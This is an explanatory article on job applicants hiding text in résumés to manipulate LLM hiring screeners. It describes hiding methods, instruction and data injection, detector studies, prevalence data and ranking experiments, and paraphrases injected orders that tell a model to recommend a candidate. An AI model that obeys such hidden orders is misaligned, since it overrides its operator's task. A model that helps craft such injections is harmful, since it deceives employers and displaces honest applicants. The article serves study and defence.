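# Documents Written to Deceive AI Screening in Hiring, Courts, Finance and Fraud Control

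## How a document can mislead an AI screener

An LLM screener uses a large language model (LLM), the type of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read a submitted document and return a score, label or verdict that affects what happens to the document. Employers use LLM screeners to sort job applications, and advertising platforms use them to check ads. Lenders, courts and security firms have used them for similar tasks. Fortune (2024) reported that half of the companies Resume Builder surveyed in October 2024 already used AI at some stage of hiring.

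The document usually comes from someone who wants a particular verdict. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes this as an inversion of the usual trust between an assessor and the material under assessment. Human assessors have always had to deal with padded and false applications, but an LLM adds a weakness because it receives both its instructions and its evidence as text. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model does what the text's author wants instead of what the operator, the organisation that runs the system, wants. The injection is indirect when the text is inside a document that the operator asked the model to read.

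### The path from file to verdict

In an invented example, a baker named Robin sends a PDF résumé to a bakery chain whose job advertisement asks for a current food-hygiene certificate. Robin's certificate expired last year, and the résumé gives the expiry date.

The screener first extracts the text. A PDF stores characters with instructions for drawing them (font, size, colour, place on the page), and extraction software commonly keeps only the characters. A recruiter who opens the file may therefore see different text from what the model receives. Hidden text is text that software extracts from a file but a person looking at the page does not see. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways in which applicants can produce it: type in the background colour, type too small to notice, text beyond the page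 edge or behind another element, and layers that a viewer does not display. One applicant instead put more than 120 lines of code into the file data of a headshot photo, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. Robin controls every part of the file, but the bakery chooses the extraction software and so controls whether any hidden text gets through.

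Next, the bakery's software builds the prompt, the complete text that goes to the model. It joins the extracted résumé to instructions that the bakery or its vendor wrote beforehand, such as a request to score the candidate against the job description and give reasons. Robin neither writes nor sees these instructions. Zhang and colleagues assume that a typical attacker knows employers screen by machine but cannot see the prompt or test drafts on the system. Such an applicant also cannot tell from a rejection what the software did with the file.

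The model then generates a reply to the prompt. Robin can influence the reply only through the words of the résumé, though these may make up most of the prompt.

Operators generally want the reply in a fixed format, such as a score out of 100, a label like "recommend" or "reject", and a few sentences of explanation. This limits a manipulated résumé to raising the score or changing the label. Many hiring systems also break the résumé into fields (employer, job title, skills, certificates) before they score anything. Barach notes that, in the study by Zhang and colleagues, fabricated qualifications can work more reliably than hidden instructions. This follows from the design, since a false certificate fits into one of the fields and an instruction does not.

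Last, a person or another program acts on the verdict. A recruiter may open the ten highest-ranked files, or software may send rejections to everyone under a cut-off. Robin has no say in this arrangement, but it determines both the value of an inflated score and the risk of seeking one. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter quoted in The Star, found an instruction to ChatGPT at the foot of an engineer's résumé only because he had changed all the text to black for review. The applicant did not get the job. As Barach points out, a hidden passage must therefore survive extraction and stay invisible to anyone who opens the file.

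### Why a model can take data for an order

An LLM receives its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers train these models to follow instructions in ordinary language, and a sentence in Robin's résumé can be worded as an instruction as easily as a sentence from the bakery. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2023), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, states that LLMs do not separate instructions from external data, so no foolproof prevention exists within the model.

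Barach states this as a formal condition. Let *I* be the region of the prompt that holds the operator's instructions. An injection requires some passage *t* of the candidate's text to fall inside that region (*t* ⊆ *I*). A system that pastes the résumé straight after the instructions, with no boundary between them, meets the condition for every file it handles. White type and the other hiding methods then serve only to hide the passage from a human reader.

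Older screening software does not have this weakness. A keyword filter counts or weighs matches against a list of terms. Robin could raise the count by hiding the words "food-hygiene certificate" in a résumé fifty times, but nothing Robin wrote could change how the filter counts. Optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a page into characters, also does not interpret what the text means. It may misread a smudged 3 as an 8, but it transcribes an instruction like any other text. Because it works from the picture, it also tends to miss white type on a white page, which text extraction picks up.

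The usual defense for LLMs is content tagging, also called fencing or channel separation. The operator marks the submitted text as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. OWASP was already advising developers in 2023 to separate and label untrusted content. But the model reads the label as more text in the same sequence, so how well it works depends on how the developer trained the model. Some researchers have trained models to follow instructions only from a reserved part of the prompt, and Barach considers that work the best evidence that separation can succeed. A small business that rents a model over the internet cannot retrain it, however, and has to rely on labels. Labels worked perfectly in Barach's own test, but the test used a simulated model that looks for instructions only outside the tagged text, so that result was guaranteed.

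### Four kinds of manipulation

Instruction injection places a command to the model inside the document. Robin adds a line in white type that tells the model to recommend the candidate whatever else the résumé contains. A recruiter who reads the page will still find the expiry date, but if the model follows the added line, the date no longer affects its recommendation. Content tagging is aimed at this kind of attack.

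With data injection, Robin's white line lists a current food-hygiene certificate and a pastry diploma that Robin never took, rather than giving the model an order. The model weighs the evidence in the file, as the bakery asked, but people reading the file cannot see some of that evidence. Tagging offers little protection because the line contains no instruction for the model to refuse. It is debatable whether this is prompt injection, since the same hidden line would have worked on a keyword filter. Zhang and colleagues include it, and their definition gives a far higher count than one limited to hidden orders.

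Dilution means surrounding incriminating content with harmless material so that the screener gives it less weight or misses it. Robin leaves the expiry date in half a line on the fifth page of a long account of prizes, recipes and grateful customers. Nothing on the page is false or hidden, and a tired recruiter might miss the date too. Zhang and colleagues found a related effect when they ran general-purpose injection detectors on résumés they had labelled by hand. The detectors did poorly, which the researchers attribute to the length of a normal résumé overwhelming the few injected words. This makes dilution somewhat more plausible but doesn't test it, because the finding concerns injection detectors and ordinary documents.

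A visible misstatement is a false claim that anyone can read. Robin changes the expiry date to one three years from now, in the same black type as everything else. The claim deceives both the recruiter and the model, and the bakery can check it by asking to see the certificate, as employers always have. Barach excludes such claims from *ResumeShield*, classing them as a problem of truthfulness.

Real documents do not always fit one of these descriptions. Firsthand's *Why Sneaky Resume Tactics May No Longer Aid Job Hunters* (2009) describes how Vincent Granville, a data-mining specialist, listed Google on his résumé although he had never worked there. He put the name among his actual employers, under a heading about the sort of companies an employer might like a candidate to have worked with, and recruiters' search software found it. Granville maintained that this was not a lie, and anyone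 who read the heading could see that he was not claiming a job at Google. The text was visible and literally true, but he had arranged it for the software.

### From hidden keywords to hidden orders

Applicants have been hiding white text in résumés for about as long as employers have used software to search them. Employers had been using such software for more than a dozen years when Firsthand published its article, which puts the start in the mid-1990s. Applicants hid keywords in white type, shrank them until a line of text looked like a ruled line, or buried them in the code of online résumés. In response, the search company Trovix had by 2009 begun giving little credit to skills that a résumé did not connect to a job, and it moved résumés with out-of-context keywords to the bottom of the results. Another vendor, VCG, highlighted every keyword so that recruiters could spot the hidden ones.

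The trick outlived these measures. The security writer Bruce Schneier took it up again in August 2023, in *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font*. Schneier (2023) explained that sorting programs rely mainly on simple pattern matching, so an applicant can paste in the whole job description as hidden text. He doubted that it would get many people hired, since an employer would eventually notice the missing skills. Fortune reported a further revival at the end of 2024.

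Prompt injection began separately, among people who were experimenting with language models. The programmer Simon Willison published a post on attacks against GPT-3, an OpenAI model, on 12 September 2022, which *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) cites. Two months later, an academic paper by Perez and Ribeiro, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), examined goal hijacking, in which an input diverts the model from its task, and prompt leaking, in which an input gets the model to reveal the operator's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both, and Perez and Ribeiro stressed that an attacker needed little skill.

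In that early work, the attacker typed directly to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, moved the attack into material that the model would fetch or receive, and named this indirect prompt injection. They tested it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. Instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them. The researchers also listed, as a possible route, emails processed by an automated spam filter, which is effectively a screener.

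OWASP (2023) used a résumé as an example of prompt injection in draft version 0.5 of its list of the ten main risks for LLM applications. An applicant uploads a résumé containing an injection, a recruiter asks the model whether the person is a good candidate, and the model answers yes regardless of the résumé's contents. The October 2023 edition kept the example and ranked prompt injection first. According to The Star, hiding instructions to chatbots became popular among applicants in 2025, as the idea spread on TikTok and Reddit.

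Prompt injection still ranked first in the August 2026 edition, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts alone. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents. OWASP explains the low count by saying that security teams work hard against injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the database would look the same if most injections failed, or if they worked and nobody noticed. The last possibility is serious for a screener because a manipulated approval looks like any other approval.

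### Telling an attempt from a success

An attempt is a document in which someone has found manipulative text. A success is a verdict that demonstrably changed because of that text. Press accounts often run the two together, and three questions help to pull them apart in any given case:

1. Did anyone find an attempt?
2. Did anyone show that a verdict changed?
3. Was the target a system in real use?

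One job seeker's story in The Star does not establish that hidden prompts helped her get interviews. The recent graduate sent her normal résumé to roughly 60 employers and got one interview. She then added hidden prompts, applied for about 30 more jobs and got six interviews. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide if the two batches of jobs were alike, but she applied to different employers at different times. The story also does not establish that any of them used an LLM screener.

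Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page with hidden text addressed to an AI ad reviewer. A heading in its report, *Fooling AI Agents*, calls this a bypass, but the researchers later write that they know of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad checker in use.

Barach's experiment has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Every injected résumé manipulated the undefended system, and the test sensibly compared each one with the same résumé minus the injection. It also counted a case as a success if the model obeyed a hidden order, which is slightly looser than requiring a changed verdict. But the 104 documents were synthetic and the model was a simulation, so the answer to the third question is no. A real LLM may score the same file differently on two runs, so the comparison would need repeating several times. An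 employer could do that with its own screener, but an applicant or a journalist usually cannot, which is one reason attempts are much better documented than successes.

Finding attempts in bulk requires software. Two measures of how well it works are precision, the share of flagged documents that are manipulated, and recall, the share of manipulated documents that the software flags. Barach reports a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.944, so the detector raised no false alarms and missed about one manipulated file in eighteen.

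Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all documents that are manipulated. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 résumés and 1% of them carry hidden injections, roughly the share that Zhang and colleagues found. A detector that catches 94% of manipulated résumés and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag 94 manipulated résumés and 99 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged résumés will be honest. If the base rate were 10%, the same detector would flag 940 manipulated résumés and 90 honest ones, and about nine in ten flags would be correct.

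A small test can easily fail to show the difference. A detector with that same error rate, one false alarm per 100 honest files, would produce no false alarms on a set as small as Barach's more than a third of the time.

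## Hidden text in 196,682 real résumés

The 1% base rate in that example comes from a study of real applications that Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026 and presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August. The résumés came from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company that took part in the research and has built the study's detectors into its product.

HireEZ removed names and contact details from the résumés and supplied them in two sets. The Applicant Match set, from a product that matches applicants to jobs, holds 83,277 résumés from July 2024 to November 2025, about 5,000 a month. The ATS set, named after the applicant tracking systems employers use to store and sort applications, holds 113,405 résumés from July 2019 to December 2025. It begins more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, when few employers could have had an LLM to screen with.

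### Finding text that a reader cannot see

General-purpose injection detectors did poorly on résumés, so Zhang and colleagues built two of their own. Both start by checking whether the text in the file matches the text on the page, regardless of how it is worded.

The rule-based detector (the Hybrid Cascade Detector in the paper) first uses ordinary software to check every piece of text for tiny type, a colour close to the background, a patch of the page where the pixels hardly vary, and a patch with almost no ink where there should be words. About 98% of résumés show none of these signs, and the detector classifies them as honest. For the remaining 2%, an LLM reads only the suspicious excerpts and judges whether each one looks like an attempt to manipulate a screener or an accident of layout. The detector flags the résumé if the LLM judges at least one excerpt to be a manipulation attempt.

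The page-comparison detector (the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer) turns each page into an image. It gives the images and the extracted text to a vision-language model, which can read both, and prompts it to list passages that appear only in the text. This could catch hiding methods that no rule covers, but it took about 25 seconds and 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds and a hundredth of a cent for the rule-based detector. Running it on the whole collection would have cost about $2,680 instead of $20, so every prevalence figure in the study comes from the rule-based detector.

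To measure errors, the researchers ran both detectors on the Applicant Match set, using OpenAI's GPT-5 for each. The page comparison often timed out, mainly on very long documents, so 62,029 résumés, about three-quarters of the set, had results from both detectors. The researchers then checked samples by hand, counting a flag as correct if the passage was in the file, was hard or impossible to see, and read like a deliberate attempt to influence screening software.

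| Verdict of the detectors | Résumés | Checked by hand | Found manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rule-based detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the page comparison flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The precision figures follow from the table. The rule-based detector flagged 793 résumés, 517 of which the page comparison also flagged. If all 517 shared flags and 60% of the other 276 are correct, about 683 of the 793 are real, or 86.1%. By the same reasoning, 558 of the 602 résumés flagged by the page comparison are real, or 92.7%. The rules produced false flags on decorative lettering, leftover watermarks and odd headers, while the page comparison's vision-language model sometimes reported that plainly visible text was missing.

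### What the applicants hid

The rule-based detector flagged 2,030 résumés across both sets, 993 in Applicant Match (1.19%) and 1,037 in ATS (0.91%). Most of them hid extra content rather than instructions to a machine. This data injection accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés in Applicant Match and 95.7% in ATS, and its most common form was a list of skills. Other applicants hid invented work history, a certificate, or the requirements of a job advertisement copied word for word.

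Zhang and colleagues do not give a combined count of résumés with explicit instructions, but it can be estimated from their percentages. The remaining 9.5% of 993 is about 94 résumés, and the remaining 4.3% of 1,037 is about 45. The total is roughly 140 of 196,682 résumés, or 7 in 10,000. Around 60% of the 140 combined several techniques, typically an order to drop the task followed by a ready-made verdict. About 28% simply asked for the job.

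None of the 2,030 contained machine-optimised text. In laboratory attacks, a program can adjust a string of characters until the string reliably produces the reply the attacker wants. The final string usually looks like gibberish. Optimisation generally requires some access to a model, and job applicants rarely know which model an employer uses.

Some of the publicity did not distinguish keywords from instructions. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article for Duke University, described the whole 1% as résumés with hidden instructions designed to trick an AI system. That is about fourteen times the number the study itself classified as containing instructions.

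Some résumés do contain hidden instructions, though, and the job board Indeed has collected many of them. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a September 2025 workshop paper by two Indeed researchers, Akdemir and Levy, reprints 13 snippets from real résumés. The wording is repetitive, and Akdemir and Levy trace much of it to phrases that circulate online. Two snippets address ChatGPT by name. In every case they identified, the text was in very small white type.

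The snippets also bear on why applicants prefer keywords, a question Zhang and colleagues left open. They suggest, among other explanations, that screening software discards crude instructions when it splits a résumé into fields. Akdemir and Levy list ten of their snippets under the résumé's summary and three under its skills, so at Indeed, at least some instructions got into the fields. Habit may be a simpler explanation, since applicants were hiding keywords long before they had chatbots to instruct.

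It is harder to say who hides text. In both hireEZ sets, the rate was somewhat higher among people with master's degrees than among those with bachelor's degrees, and higher among entry-level and executive candidates than among managers. The technology industry had the most flagged résumés only because it had the most résumés; its rate was close to average. Arts and design had one of the highest rates, but it was based on very few cases, and some of those may be false alarms, which decorative lettering is known to cause. Zhang and colleagues warn against using any of these differences to judge individual applicants.

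### Is 1% too high or too low?

Zhang and colleagues call their prevalence figure a conservative lower bound because the detector must miss some hidden text. But the detector also produces false alarms, which inflate the figure.

The 62,029 résumés that both detectors processed allow a rough check of the rule-based detector's count. It flagged 793 of them. The hand checks imply that about 724 were manipulated: the 517 that both detectors flagged, about 166 of those that only the rule-based detector flagged, and 41 of those that only the page comparison flagged. The rule-based count was therefore about 69 too high, unless both detectors missed at least 69 manipulated résumés, or about one in 880, among the 61,151 that they passed.

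The audit of passed résumés was too small to show how many manipulated résumés the detector missed. At a miss rate of one in 880, a random sample of 100 would contain no missed injection about nine times out of ten. The audit is also compatible with much higher rates. Even if 3% of the passed résumés were manipulated, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in twenty, the usual statistical cut-off. At that rate, some 1,800 manipulated résumés would have gone undetected. True prevalence in these files would then be about 4%, and the rule-based detector would have found little more than a quarter of the cases.

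That extreme is unlikely, since two very different detectors would both have to miss the same files. One percent is a reasonable estimate, but the published evidence does not show that the true rate is at least that high. The hand checks covered only Applicant Match, so nobody has measured how many of the 1,037 flags in the older and more varied ATS set are false. The code is public, so other researchers can run the detectors on other résumés, but privacy rules and contracts prevent hireEZ from releasing the files for a recount.

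Even a correct flag does not show who hid the text. Tianlong Chen, a co-author who was hireEZ's chief AI scientist when the company collected the data, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates with hidden text already in them. Akdemir and Levy make a similar point about third-party résumé tools that insert an injection without the applicant's permission, so they would rather make the injection fail than punish the applicant.

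### A peak in 2024, then a decline

In the ATS set, the rate of injected résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In Applicant Match, which begins in July 2024, the rate fell from around 1.5% to about 1.0% by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that prevalence has risen noticeably over the past one to two years, but in both sets it was lower in late 2025 than in mid-2024.

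These are small numbers of people. If the ATS résumés were spread evenly over the period, each half-year would have about 8,700. Roughly 105 of those would be flagged in the peak half-year, compared with 50 to 70 per half-year in the earlier years.

The estimated number of manipulated résumés still grew, because hireEZ was handling more résumés altogether. Zhang and colleagues explain this in the body of the paper, and the growing number matters to a company that has to review the flags. Kingery reported that "the numbers rose sevenfold" between July 2024 and November 2025 and presented this as a sign of a fast-growing trend. If the count rose sevenfold while the rate fell by a third, the total volume of résumés must have grown about tenfold, so the increase reflects the growth of hireEZ's product. In the same month, the law firm Mintz (2026) warned employers about the "rising threat" of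 such tactics.

The hidden text from 2019 in the ATS set consists mainly of skills, experience and phrases from job advertisements, which applicants presumably hid to match keyword searches. Zhang and colleagues still count these cases as prompt injection. By that definition, the rate was already more than half its 2024 level before LLM screening became common.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 2024 jump came from growing awareness of prompt injection, after a widely reported incident with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and warnings from OWASP. This would explain hidden instructions better than hidden keywords, which made up over nine-tenths of the cases. Publicity for the keyword trick fits at least as well, and Fortune reported in December 2024 that the trick had returned. The researchers suspect that the decline came from applicants growing more cautious as employers learned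 of the practice. They did not test either explanation.

The chatbot trick took off in 2025, according to The Star, while hireEZ's overall rate was falling. Both can be true if hidden instructions spread while hidden keywords declined. Explicit instructions appear in about 11 of every 10,000 résumés in Applicant Match, the more recent set, and 4 of every 10,000 in ATS. But the two sets draw on different groups of applicants, and the paper doesn't give a yearly count of instructions, which would answer the question.

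### What a low base rate does to a detector

Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 were manipulated. One of them, DataSentinel, caught 87 of the manipulated résumés (87% recall), but these made up only 0.9% of everything it flagged (0.9% precision). It therefore flagged about 9,700 résumés, including about 9,600 of the 9,900 from honest applicants. Picking résumés at random would have been slightly more precise, since 1% of a random selection would be manipulated.

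The other two detectors made the opposite error, each missing more than nine in ten manipulated résumés. PromptArmor flagged about a dozen résumés and was right about seven of them, and PromptGuard flagged about eleven and was right about five. Both are designed to detect orders, which only about one in ten of the manipulated résumés in this collection contains. Software can't distinguish a hidden list of programming languages from an ordinary one unless it can detect that the text is hidden.

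The test also favored hireEZ's own two detectors, because both had flagged all 100 of the manipulated résumés and neither had flagged any of the honest ones. The detectors would therefore have scored perfectly, and the researchers sensibly gave no score for them.

Indeed's figures are a useful comparison because they cover only hidden instructions. In *RAPIDS*, Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026) describe a monitoring system that samples 5% of the résumés uploaded each day and uses an LLM to pick out suspected injections. They estimate that at least about 1 in 10,000 résumés contains one, compared with the 7 in 10,000 that the hireEZ figures imply. Differences between the two companies' applicants, false flags at hireEZ or misses at Indeed could explain the gap. On either estimate, hidden instructions are rare as a share of résumés, but a company that processes millions of résumés a day still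 receives many of them. Augey and colleagues extracted 737 distinct instructions from real résumés to use as raw material for training a detector.

General-purpose detectors failed again on real résumés that contained such instructions. Of the detectors that Augey and colleagues tried, one found two of the 168 résumés and another found three. Keywords cannot explain these failures, which supports the view that detectors miss a few injected words when the document is long.

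Their own system did far better. A small model trained on résumé injections screens every file and passes suspicious ones to a larger LLM to check. In its best configuration, the system caught 165 of the 168 and wrongly flagged 3 of 1,777 honest résumés, a precision of 98%. However, Augey and colleagues had included a high share of manipulated files in the test so that they could measure recall. In a million résumés at Indeed's minimum base rate, about 100 would be manipulated, and the system would catch 98 of them. At the same false alarm rate, it would also flag about 1,700 honest résumés, so only about one flag in eighteen would be correct.

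That projection rests on only three false alarms, so the true ratio could easily be several times better or worse. But when hidden text is this rare, a person needs to check what even an excellent detector flags. Natalie Park, a recruiter for the e-commerce company Commercetools, told The New York Times, in a report The Star reprinted, that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidates who used it. Apart from any legal duty to candidates, a recruiter who did the same based on unchecked flags would mostly be rejecting honest people.

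### Why surveys give much higher figures

The highest figure in circulation comes from a survey of 4,136 job seekers, recruiters and hiring managers in four countries, which the hiring-software company Greenhouse reported in *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025). Of the 1,200 American job seekers, 41% said they had used prompt injections, which Greenhouse describes as "hidden text designed to bypass AI filters". Of those who had not, 52% said they were considering it.

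The same company estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, The Star reported. Dodds (2025) adds in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* that this estimate covered "resume hacks" in general, including AI prompts.

Part of the gap arises because the survey counts people, while the estimate counts documents. Someone who hid text once and then sent 50 ordinary applications would still answer yes. But this can't easily explain the whole gap, because if users and non-users apply equally often, the two figures agree only when users hide text in about one application in forty. Undetected résumés don't fully explain the gap either, since even the most pessimistic reading of hireEZ's audit gives a prevalence of around 4%.

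The question itself is a more likely explanation. An applicant who copied phrases from a job advertisement into a résumé, in ordinary black type, might well say they had tried to get past an AI filter. The Interview Guys' *41% of Job Seekers Are Hiding Secret Text in Their Resumes*, an article on a careers website, suggests that respondents confused the two practices or exaggerated, and notes that the company behind the survey sells software to detect this behaviour. The company's announcement gives the sample sizes but not the exact question or how the company found its respondents. The 41% figure is better evidence of how familiar the idea has become than of how many résumés contain hidden text.

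Greenhouse also found that 22% of American hiring managers had caught applicants hiding prompts in résumés. That result fits a rate of 1% as well as it fits the higher figure. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a manager who receives 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one that does.

ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, reports a figure between these extremes. Max Leaming, its head of data analytics, told The New York Times, in the report reprinted by The Star, that the firm detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. He was more cautious with Dodds, saying that the share of all résumés was probably a "single digit percentage". The firm has not published its method, and not all hidden text is manipulation. In hireEZ's collection, the rules flagged possible hidden text in about 2% of résumés, and the LLM then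 classified nearly half of those as accidents of layout.

### No record of what happened next

The hireEZ study cannot show that any attempt worked. The résumés came with no record of whether the applicant advanced, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test hidden text on live systems because doing so might have harmed real candidates. They also do not establish that an LLM read most of the files, and it is very unlikely that one read the oldest. Neil Gong, a co-author at Duke, told Kingery that a few years ago these attacks "would have been completely effective", but nothing in the study supports that. According to Chen, people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions.

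Some applicants have described their own results with hidden text. In the New York Times report that The Star reprinted, Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, said he added hidden praise to his résumé, uploaded it to Indeed and got five interview invitations within days. At least one recruiter found the text and rejected him. In August 2026, Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* retold the story of a Reddit user who, after months without success, hid an instruction in his résumé and had an interview in under 24 hours. The lawyer who writes the blog wrote "Who knows" about whether the prompt had caused it. People for whom the trick did nothing have little reason to post about it.

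Most recruiters who have spoken publicly think hidden text does not work. Leaming told Dodds that the odds had been acceptable two years earlier but were now "incredibly slim". Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, could not think of one legitimate tracking system it would work on. He argued that these systems look for evidence on the employer's criteria, so an applicant who knew enough to write an effective injection could use that knowledge to write a better résumé. *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025) collects similar warnings, including that the trick can lose a candidate the interview.

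Recruiters' accounts are incomplete, however, because they know only about the attempts they detect. Leaming's own firm has found some prompts only after they had passed its checks, The Star reported, including an instruction to always rank one named candidate first. His colleague Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, ManpowerGroup's chief innovation officer, had also been less dismissive of hidden keywords. He said in 2024, according to Fortune, that they do work, but estimated without giving data that they might account for only 10% or 15% of the variability between an accepted résumé and a rejected one.

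The reports from September 2026 are similar. People Matters, citing a Business Insider article, reports that Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job. The text instructed AI systems to rate the applicant as highly qualified regardless of credentials. The same article quotes Nathalia Aryani, a human-resources director, who says recruiters often review applications in batches and stop once they have enough good candidates, so they may never see a résumé with an inflated score.

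## Experiments on whether manipulated résumés rank higher

Researchers can test whether hidden text works by giving a screener the same résumé with and without it in a laboratory and comparing the results. Records of real applications cannot settle the question because they don't show how the same résumé would have fared without the hidden text. Four studies have run this comparison since December 2025, three with real language models and one with a simulation. None tested a hiring product in use.

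### One added sentence among ten candidates

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a very mild manipulation. The researchers wrote synthetic résumés for an IT support job and asked a model to rank ten candidates. All the résumés followed one template and met the advertised minimum of five years' experience. The researchers then added one sentence, containing no new qualifications, to one résumé and asked for a new ranking. The sentence either praised the candidate in general terms or ordered the model to place the candidate above everyone else.

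The experiment consisted of 100 rounds on each of two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with the résumés shuffled every round. Rank gain is the number of places the résumé moved up compared with the ranking without the added sentence. The success rate is the share of rounds in which it moved up. In the equal pool, all ten candidates had five years' experience. In the mixed pool, the five stronger candidates had ten years' experience and the five weaker ones had five.

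| Candidate who adds the sentence | Sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2: gain, success | GPT-4o-mini: gain, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the equal pool | Praise | 4.2 places, 86% | 0.6 places, 7% |
| Anyone in the equal pool | Order | 4.1 places, 85% | 2.4 places, 60% |
| Stronger, mixed pool | Praise | 1.5 places, 59% | 0.1 places, 14% |
| Stronger, mixed pool | Order | 2.0 places, 79% | 1.0 places, 49% |
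| Weaker, mixed pool | Praise | 3.0 places, 41% | 0.0 places, 7% |
| Weaker, mixed pool | Order | 6.5 places, 93% | 2.6 places, 46% |

DeepSeek's results in the equal pool are close to the maximum. A résumé among nine equals starts in place 5.5 on average, so the average gain cannot exceed 4.5 places. The one in ten that starts first cannot improve, so the success rate cannot exceed 90%. With an average gain of 4.2 places, the résumé with the added sentence finished between first and second on average.

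With the direct order in their résumé, candidates with half the experience usually beat nearly all the stronger ones on DeepSeek. The five weaker résumés could at worst fill places six to ten, an average of eight, so a gain of 6.5 places puts the manipulated one at 1.5 or better. Baxi and colleagues conclude that manipulation can "occasionally" lift a weaker candidate over a stronger one, which understates the DeepSeek result. The word describes GPT-4o-mini better, since the order helped a weaker candidate there in fewer than half the rounds.

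A simplified example shows why the gap between candidates matters. Suppose Robin has five years' experience, another baker has ten, and the model in effect treats the difference as worth 10 points. A sentence of praise worth 4 points would leave Robin behind, but an order worth 15 would put Robin ahead. If the two bakers had equal experience, even the 4 points would be enough to put Robin ahead. A language model doesn't literally add up points, but the example fits the results and suggests that the risk is greatest near a cut-off, where candidates tend to be similar.

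### Why the gain shrinks when others copy it

The researchers also added the sentence to several résumés at once, over 30 rounds. In DeepSeek's equal pool, the gain fell steadily as more résumés carried the sentence, and the success rate approached zero when about 80% did. With GPT-4o-mini, the gain fell in the same way when the sentence was an order, but praise had little effect however many résumés carried it. Gains also faded in the mixed pool when the researchers manipulated only the weaker candidates' résumés or only the stronger ones'.

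Part of the reason is that only one candidate can come first. Suppose ten equally good bakers apply, and the model always puts those with an added sentence at the top, in random order. If *k* of them add one, they share the top *k* places, so their average place is (*k* + 1)/2. That is (10 − *k*)/2 places better than the 5.5 they would otherwise expect.

| Bakers who add the sentence | Their average place | Their average gain | Average place of the others | Average loss of the others |
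|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 1 | 9.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0 | – | – |

In this example, as more bakers cheat, each cheater gains less compared with the start, but the incentive to cheat stays the same. An honest baker who adds the sentence moves up 4.5 places on average, however many others have already done so. When all ten cheat, nobody is better off than at the start, but anyone who stops drops to last place.

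DeepSeek departed somewhat from this pattern. When eight of the ten résumés were manipulated, more than half of the eight should still have moved up, but the success rate was near zero. The model may have given the sentence less weight once almost every résumé contained it. Baxi and colleagues attribute the decline to competition for the top places and did not measure what happened to the honest applicants. Even a gain that looks negligible could hurt those applicants, because each place gained comes at another candidate's expense. If eight résumés gain an average of a quarter of a place, the other two lose an average of one place.

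Competition among manipulated résumés is unlikely to protect employers at present. If about 1% of résumés carry hidden text, as in the hireEZ collection, fewer than one in 200 pools of ten résumés would contain two with hidden text. A manipulated résumé would usually be the only one in its pool, which is when it gains most.

### The type of text and the choice of model

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of manipulation on more models. They collected 1,000 real LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 real job advertisements in 14 fields, matched profiles to jobs by text similarity, and tested 150 of the pairs. A model labelled each pair as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if it raised the label at least one step above the one the same model gave the unaltered profile.

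The researchers tried four types of hidden text, each in four places in the profile. One gave the model an order. Two were forms of data injection, which added either keywords from the job advertisement or an invented job history. The fourth, which they call job manipulation, claimed that the employer had relaxed its requirements. They tested nine models, three of them at two levels of reasoning (the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers), for a total of twelve configurations. Success rates for some of these configurations follow.

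| Model | Order | Invented experience | Keywords | Job manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 29% | 14% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 8% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 40% | 7% | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 33% | 46% | 23% | 81% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 23% | 33% | 14% | 68% |
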